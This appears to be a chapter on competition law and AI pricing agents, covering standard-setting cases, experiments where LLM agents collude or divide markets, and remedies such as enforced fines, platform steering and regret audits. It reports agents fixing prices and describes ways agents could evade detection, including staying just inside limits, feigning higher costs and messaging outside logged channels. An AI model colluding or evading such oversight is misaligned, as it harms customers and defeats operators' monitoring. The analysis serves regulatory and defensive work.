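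A columnist in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, worries that the legal doctrine that applies to AI agents may cover too much. Nine years earlier, he had predicted that competition law would be unable to deal with colluding algorithms. His worry is reasonable where a firm could be liable merely because its agent's prices converged with a rival's. Lee's GPT sellers lost money by charging more than a monopolist would, and a rule based on high prices alone would punish such mistakes as well as collusion.

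The argument that competition law has a gap is less convincing for agents that negotiate. A firm whose agent wrote "nobody sells below $2.15" has done what cartel law has always prohibited, even though software sent the message. The gap is limited to agents that enforce a high price without messages or shared data, which makes it narrower than either side's general claims suggest. Experiments so far have found this behavior clearly in Q-learning programs but only occasionally in language models.

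### When competitors may write a standard

Competitors are usually allowed to agree on a standard, but never on a price. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on a standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Meeting these conditions does not protect a standard used as cover for price fixing. US courts apply the rule of reason to most standards. The Supreme Court ruled against the Sugar Institute and the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose rules did more than set a standard.

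*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how a group can abuse an open procedure. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many US states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic pipes for electrical wiring and asked the association to approve them. An expert panel agreed, but the members still had to vote at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube was the largest US producer of steel pipes for wiring. It and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal to approve plastic pipes. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without their votes.

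Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them. A jury later found that Allied Tube had unreasonably restrained trade. Allied Tube argued that it was immune because people may lobby for a law even when their aim is to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included firms with a financial interest in the result. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the process.

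Competitors can also use a technical agreement to avoid making better products. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding on diesel exhaust cleaning. Daimler also took part, but escaped a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel. The firms' diesel cars used a fluid called AdBlue to remove harmful nitrogen oxides, and a larger tank would let a car use more of the fluid or go longer between refills. The three firms agreed on tank sizes and shared estimates of how much fluid a car would use, so each knew that the others would not try to clean much better than the law required.

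This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development. The Commission did not object to the firms standardising the opening through which drivers fill the tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid or jointly developing software for dosing it. An agreed tank size makes cleaner cars less likely, while a common opening lets drivers refill anywhere and leaves every firm free to build a cleaner car.

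### If agents wrote the standard

Ten seller agents that agree not to ship anything with a failure rate above 1 per cent have set a minimum standard of quality. If they also agree not to advertise a failure rate below 0.5 per cent, they cap the quality any of them can advertise, which resembles the car makers' agreement. An agent might propose this cap innocently, to avoid an expensive contest over quality.

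Agents can easily open participation to everyone, but this is easy to abuse. The steel group had to find 230 real people and bring them to a meeting, whereas a seller using agents could add 230 votes for $1,150 if a new account costs $5. A vote among agents would mean little unless each owner had one vote, and even then firms with a stake in the outcome could dominate it. Buyers' agents and potential newcomers would also need a say.

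Transparency would require agents to publish their proposals, tests and reasons in a form that people can follow. Agents can exchange thousands of messages in the time a small firm takes to read the agenda. In Anthropic's software dispute, a record of the rejected tests would have exposed the bias of the Mythos 5 agent that chose the test. But published records should leave out sellers' costs and planned prices, which would help the sellers collude.

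A voluntary standard can also be compulsory in practice. Nobody has to follow the 1 per cent rule, but a seller that ignores it disappears from the directory, and its customers may never see it again. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), which concerned a shop expelled from a buying cooperative, the Supreme Court asked whether the group had market power or controlled something that a firm needs to compete. A court could ask the same about the directory. Exclusion does little harm if buyers search five directories, but it is close to a ban if every buyer's agent searches the same one.

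Fair access depends largely on cost. If inspecting a product costs $1 a unit, a fee of about $1 is easy to defend, while a $50,000 joining fee would keep out small sellers however good their products were. A newcomer also needs the technical documents, the same tests as existing members and somebody independent to hear its appeal. An agent that rejects sellers using a private score would fail the fair-access condition even if it scored everyone the same way, because a rejected seller could not find out what to improve.

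A standard may specify how sellers *present* a price, but it should not set the price, limit discounts or require sellers to show each other their private offers. An agent allowed to negotiate "terms of trade" may not follow this distinction unless its instructions state it explicitly.

Some standards may arise without any agreement, as when Flint Ashery's agents settled on the letter M. If thousands of shopping agents came to prefer one order format this way, a seller that could not use it might lose its customers even though nobody had agreed to exclude it. If a dominant company had steered the agents towards its own format, a court could examine that company's conduct, because rules on monopoly power can apply to a single firm. If no company had done so, the seller would probably have no case and would have to adopt the format or pay for a converter.

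## Rules and market designs meant to prevent collusion

Customers may have overpaid for years by the time a court decides a case. Owners can act earlier by forbidding their agents to collude, and marketplace operators can do so by fining sellers or changing which offers customers see.

### A written ban and enforced fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a ban and fines in Lin's market, where two firms can raise prices by each taking one of the two products. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in identical and mixed pairs. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs.

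In the first condition, the agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts prohibited colluding, dividing the market and holding back output. The prompts also warned the agents that they might be monitored, but did not mention a penalty.

In the third, software enforced the rules through what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a governance graph, a public list of the standings a firm can have and the events that move it from one to another. Every firm starts as active. If a detection program finds signs of collusion in the firms' output and market shares, the firm gets a warning with no fine. If the signs persist, it pays 35 per cent of its profit for the round, and later 75 or 100 per cent. As a last resort, the software suspends it for several rounds.

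A firm can also recover its standing. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two clean rounds in a row earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level. A second program, the controller, can apply only the penalties in the published rules, and it logs each penalty it applies. Every round, both agents see each firm's standing and advice on how to recover.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from tier 0, no evidence of collusion, to tier 4, severe collusion.

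| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The enforced rules lowered the average tier for all three models and all three mixed pairs. The ban had no reliable effect, as the average under the ban fell from 3.2 to 2.4 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 with GPT-5 Mini.

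Some prompts can still reduce collusion. A sentence about undercutting lowered prices in the experiments of Fish and colleagues, and a sentence about the time horizon stopped GPT-5.2 from matching price cuts. Those sentences changed what the agents paid attention to or aimed for. The ban didn't change the agents' goal of long-run profit, and dividing the market still served that goal.

Fines make dividing the market less profitable. With the costs in Lin's example, a firm earns $1,800 a round by dividing the market and $1,444 by competing, a difference of $356. A 35 per cent fine on $1,800 is $630, which removes the gain if the firm expects to pay it in at least 57 per cent of rounds. A 100 per cent fine removes the gain if the firm expects to pay it in at least 20 per cent of rounds.

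The threat of a fine often failed to deter firms. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it suspended firms 12 times. Of the 90 runs, 81 had at least one penalty. A real operator would therefore have to keep collecting fines, and sellers would probably contest many of them.

### What the collusion score leaves out

The tiers measure how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with ordinary competition. In Lin's example, a firm under ordinary competition makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. A firm reaches tier 4 if about 84 per cent of its output is in one product.

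The score does not include prices, so it would be 0 if the two firms kept their competitive market shares but cut the total output of each product from 73 units to 60. The price would rise from about $63 to the monopoly price of $70, and each firm would earn about $1,582 instead of $1,444. The detection program also looks for sudden joint changes and unusually similar output, but it would probably miss this scheme if the firms cut their output gradually.

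The program that triggered the fines used the same two measures as the score, and the notices told firms to diversify across products. The experiment is good evidence that fines can make agents stop specialising, but weaker evidence that customers paid less. Average profits fell by 16 per cent, partly because of the fines.

The agents under the written ban were also told not to specialise, so that instruction alone probably does not explain the difference. But the enforced rules added fines, regular warnings and updates on the rival's standing all at once. Further runs with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

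The researchers wrote the rules themselves, tried several versions in this market, dropped those that failed to reduce severe market division, and ran new trials with the version they chose. The new trials guard against a lucky result, but they don't test whether the rules work in other markets. If the firms' costs were $40 and $60 instead of $40 and $50, honest competitors would split the market for each product 80 to 20. That split would exceed the published concentration limit for relief, so a firm could keep paying fines just because it makes one product at a lower cost.

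The experiment also provides little evidence about larger markets, because it had only two sellers and no messages between them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just inside fixed limits. They have not yet tested the rules on agents that try to evade them.

### Remedies borrowed from human cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews how authorities fight human cartels and proposes equivalent measures for AI agents.

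Some of their sanctions resemble the fines above. An operator could also take away an agent's private messages or shared memory, restrict it to less valuable trades, or exclude it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that damages, unlike a fixed fine, grow with the overcharge. Each software-subscription seller gains $16 a round by charging $12 instead of $8, so it would recover a single $200 fine in 13 rounds. Damages of $4 on each of its 12 sales would cost it $48 every round.

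Leniency programmes reward the first member to report a cartel. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined other members €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues describe a version for pricing software that Banerjee proposed in 2023. A platform promises to compensate the first seller that cuts a collusive price for the revenue it loses if the others retaliate with lower prices.

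Suppose the platform guarantees a subscription seller the $144 a round that the seller earns under the agreement. The seller can cut its price from $12 to $9, earn $162, and still receive $144 a round during the price war that follows. Its rival knows this, so in theory neither seller can rely on the agreement and the platform never has to pay.

In practice the platform might pay often, because an ordinary competitive response to a price cut can look much like a punishment. Sellers could also take turns at colluding and cutting prices to collect the money.

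Other remedies make it harder for sellers to watch each other. The European Commission required container shipping companies to stop announcing price increases they were not bound to carry out. A platform could similarly show sellers only average prices, after a delay. This would make it harder for sellers to detect a rival undercutting them, but also harder to respond to ordinary changes in the market.

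A platform can also bring in new sellers or change who competes with whom. When a fourth mobile operator entered the French market in 2012, the three established firms launched the low-cost brands they had previously avoided. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, pairing Q-learning programs with new rivals broke up most of their coordination, but the programs had stopped learning. This may work less well on language models, because some start with high prices whoever their rivals are. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing different models in a market, but experiments with such markets support this only weakly.

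### Four obstacles

Idowu and colleagues discuss four obstacles that affect most of these remedies. The first is attribution. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent, training run or part of a model produced the collusion. This is a serious problem for a developer that wants to repair the model, but less so for an authority that wants to recover money, because the authority can hold the owner responsible without finding the faulty part.

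The second obstacle is establishing an agent's identity. A developer could replace a sanctioned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" that differs by 1 per cent and claim that the new agent has a clean record. Registering agents to their owners would help with this, as it does with unpaid fines.

Agents may also adapt to what the operator measures. Public rules are fair to honest sellers, but they also let a colluding agent see which limits to stay under. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest adding random audits. An operator could publish what it prohibits and how large the penalties are, but keep the timing of its audits secret.

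The hardest problem is telling collusion from useful or innocent coordination. If a supplier raises its prices, every seller may cut output in the same week. The detection program in the governance experiment would flag this, although each seller may only be reacting to its own costs. Offering leniency for confessions has a related problem, because an agent that has learned to keep prices high may not represent this as collusion and so would have nothing to confess.

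### Showing customers the cheaper seller

A platform can reward price cuts to try to prevent collusion without having to judge anyone's intentions. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure to customers when they lower their prices.

Under the simplest rule, the platform shows customers only the sellers with the lowest prices. Competing sellers then cut their prices to cost so that they appear, but customers have fewer products to choose from. In a 2020 working paper, Johnson and colleagues showed that customers gain overall if the platform displays more than about 37 per cent of the products. If the sellers collude successfully despite the rule, customers always lose.

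The table compares displaying both sellers in Calvano's market with displaying only the cheaper one, assuming 100 buyers. The buyers' gain is the value they get from the market minus what they pay.

| | Both displayed | Only the cheaper displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers | Price $1.47, buyers gain $72 | Price $1.00, buyers gain $100 |
| Colluding sellers | Price $1.92, buyers gain $33 | Price $1.80, buyers gain $29 |

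The colluding sellers both charge $1.80, and the platform picks one at random to show each round. Buyers pay less than before, but many would have preferred the hidden product. The rule makes collusion somewhat harder because a seller that undercuts now wins every customer. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.39 to 0.5, but software that reprices every few minutes has a discount factor far above that.

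A second rule makes it harder for rivals to punish a price cut. After a seller cuts its price, the platform keeps sending it extra customers until it raises its price again or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. If the seller cuts from $1.80 to $1.60 and the margin is 20 cents, a rival must charge less than $1.40 to win those extra customers, so matching the cut is no longer enough. In theory, this rule can prevent full collusion even between extremely patient sellers.

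Johnson and colleagues tested both rules with Q-learning programs. The simple rule lowered prices, but sometimes by too little to make up for buyers' loss of choice. The second rule lowered prices much further, and in some simulations buyers' gains rose by more than 75 per cent. According to the 2023 paper, the second rule stopped the programs from taking turns serving customers and sharing the profits.

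Such a rule might also have changed the outcome of the Arena agreement at $2.15. When Sol cut its price to $2.14, its rivals only had to match it. If the rule had required a margin of 20 cents, they would have had to go below $1.94 to win back the favoured position. But no published study appears to have tested the rule on language models, which may respond differently from Q-learning programs.

The margin hurts honest sellers. A newcomer that charges 10 cents less than the favoured seller does not replace it, although customers would be better off with the cheaper offer. Also, in the model, all products are equally good on average. If customers cannot judge quality, a platform that favours low prices could drive out careful sellers, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. The platform would first need a reliable quality check.

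### Measuring a seller's regret

An authority can instead check whether a seller is missing chances to earn more. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) bases an audit on regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by charging different prices while everyone else's prices stayed the same.

When both subscription sellers charge $12, either could have earned $18 more by charging $9, so each has a regret of $18 a round. When both charge $8, the regret is zero. The audit deliberately ignores how a rival might retaliate against a lower price, so a seller that keeps its price high for fear of a price war will fail the audit.

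The auditor makes this comparison separately for each price the seller used. An example from Hartline and colleagues, rescaled here to dollars, shows why. No buyer would pay more than $100. One seller always charges $66. The other can recognise buyers who would pay at most $50 for either product, and charges them $30 and everyone else $66. No single price would have earned this second seller more, so a simple comparison finds no regret. But the separate comparison shows that it would have earned more by replacing its $66 price with $60.

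This version of regret also allows prices to move together for innocent reasons. Hotels in a business district can all raise prices on weekdays and still pass the audit, provided each price is a good response to that day's demand. The audit handles the supplier's cost increase less well because it assumes that a seller's own costs stay fixed.

The auditor needs experiments to estimate what other prices would have earned. In the 2024 design, the seller's software occasionally tries each possible price and records how likely it was to choose that price. If it charges $9 in 5 per cent of rounds, the auditor counts each of those rounds 20 times to estimate the result of always charging $9. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below the chosen limit will very probably pass, and one whose regret is at least twice the limit will very probably fail.

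Some honest sellers never use certain prices, such as $3.00 when they prefer $2.99. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore has the auditor make the assumption about untested prices that is least favorable to the seller. Since a higher price normally does not increase sales, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at $3.00 as at $2.99. The seller passes the audit if its regret is still low under that assumption.

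The audit doesn't require access to the software's code or evidence of messages. But it can also fail sellers that are just bad at pricing. A small shop that always adds 50 cents to its costs may have high regret without colluding. Hartline and colleagues accept this because algorithms that pass the audit exist and sellers can easily adapt others to pass. That argument is reasonable for a large platform's pricing tool but less so for a shopkeeper's own simple program.

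### How sellers can pass and still charge too much

A seller can pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it has. The competitive price for two subscription sellers with no costs is $8, but it would be $12 if each subscription cost $6 to supply. If the auditor considers a cost of $6 plausible, both sellers can charge $12 and pass. If the auditor knows that the cost is at most $3, the measured regret at $12 is $4.50 a round, still much less than the true $18.

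In the 2025 study's simulations, Q-learning sellers failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow and accurate range for their costs, but passed when the range extended far above the true cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market. This makes the audit more reliable, but also slower and easier to dispute.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that auditing only one of two sellers is not enough. If the first seller in a market uses a program with almost no regret, the second can choose a fixed pattern of prices to which the program's best response is a high price. Prices can then reach a substantial fraction of the monopoly level without either seller threatening the other. The first seller would still pass the audit because it is responding well to its rival.

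Even that may fail if sellers coordinate only the timing of their prices. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes profitable collusion in which each seller's prices, taken alone, look exactly like those in a competitive market. In the subscription market, suppose each seller charges $9 in half of the weeks and holds a $7 sale in the others. Each earns an average of $126 a week if they choose their sale weeks independently and $127 if they agree to hold sales in the same weeks, but each seller's own price record looks the same in both cases.

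Their regret also falls, from $2 a week to about $1.13, so the audit is less likely to catch them when they coordinate. The gain here is tiny, and an authority could notice that the sales coincide, but that may also happen when both firms use the same software without intending to collude. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* reports a similar effect with language models and recommends estimating how many independent decision-makers a market has. The estimate could reveal that a market depends on one adviser, even if nobody can prove a conspiracy.

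### Who can run each remedy

The remedies need different information and impose different costs.

| Remedy | What somebody has to observe | Cost to honest sellers | Who has to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the prompt | The agent's instructions | Very little | The agent's owner |
| Enforced fines | Every seller's output and market share | Fines for innocent specialisation | An operator that can collect fines |
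| Guarantee for price cutters | Prices, revenue and the order of price cuts | Little, but the platform may pay for ordinary competition | The platform |
| Steering customers | Current and past prices | Less exposure for some good offers | The platform |
| Delayed or average price data | Which data sellers receive | Slower responses to the market | The platform or a regulator |
| Regret audit | A seller's prices and sales, and a range for its costs | Record-keeping and price experiments | A regulator or independent auditor |

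An investigator could test for punishment by forcing one agent to cut its price in a copy of the market and watching how the others respond. This would give better evidence than a regret audit, but the investigator would need the software itself.

The platform often has the best data and the most direct control, but its interests may differ from its customers'. Suppose steering in Calvano's market lowers the price from a collusive $1.92 to $1.00. With 100 buyers, sales rise from 73 to 98, but total revenue falls from about $140 to $98. A platform that takes a fixed fee per sale would earn more, while one that takes a percentage of revenue would lose about 30 per cent of its income. Leaving aside how the fees affect prices, a platform that takes a percentage has little reason to adopt steering unless lower prices attract many new customers.

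A firm should probably still forbid its agents to collude, because the ban takes almost no effort and might stop some agents from proposing an illegal deal. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested only agents that could not talk, so their result is weak evidence of how well a ban prevents written agreements. The firm would still need to read its agents' messages to find out whether they obey.

Private bargaining is harder to supervise than public prices. PYMNTS, a payments news site, warns that agents negotiating over something like the last seat on a flight could reach cartel-like results without leaving a usable record. A platform can require agents to bargain through a logged channel, as Idowu and colleagues recommend for messages generally. But OpenAI's agents built their own message board, so some conversations may take place outside the logged channel.

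Cutting off all communication would also stop agents from sharing delivery times, agreeing on an order format or warning each other about a fraudulent supplier. Steering and regret audits interfere less with this cooperation because they apply to prices rather than messages, but for the same reason, neither would detect a quality rule that established sellers wrote to keep out a newcomer. Somebody would still have to examine the rule and hear the newcomer's complaint.
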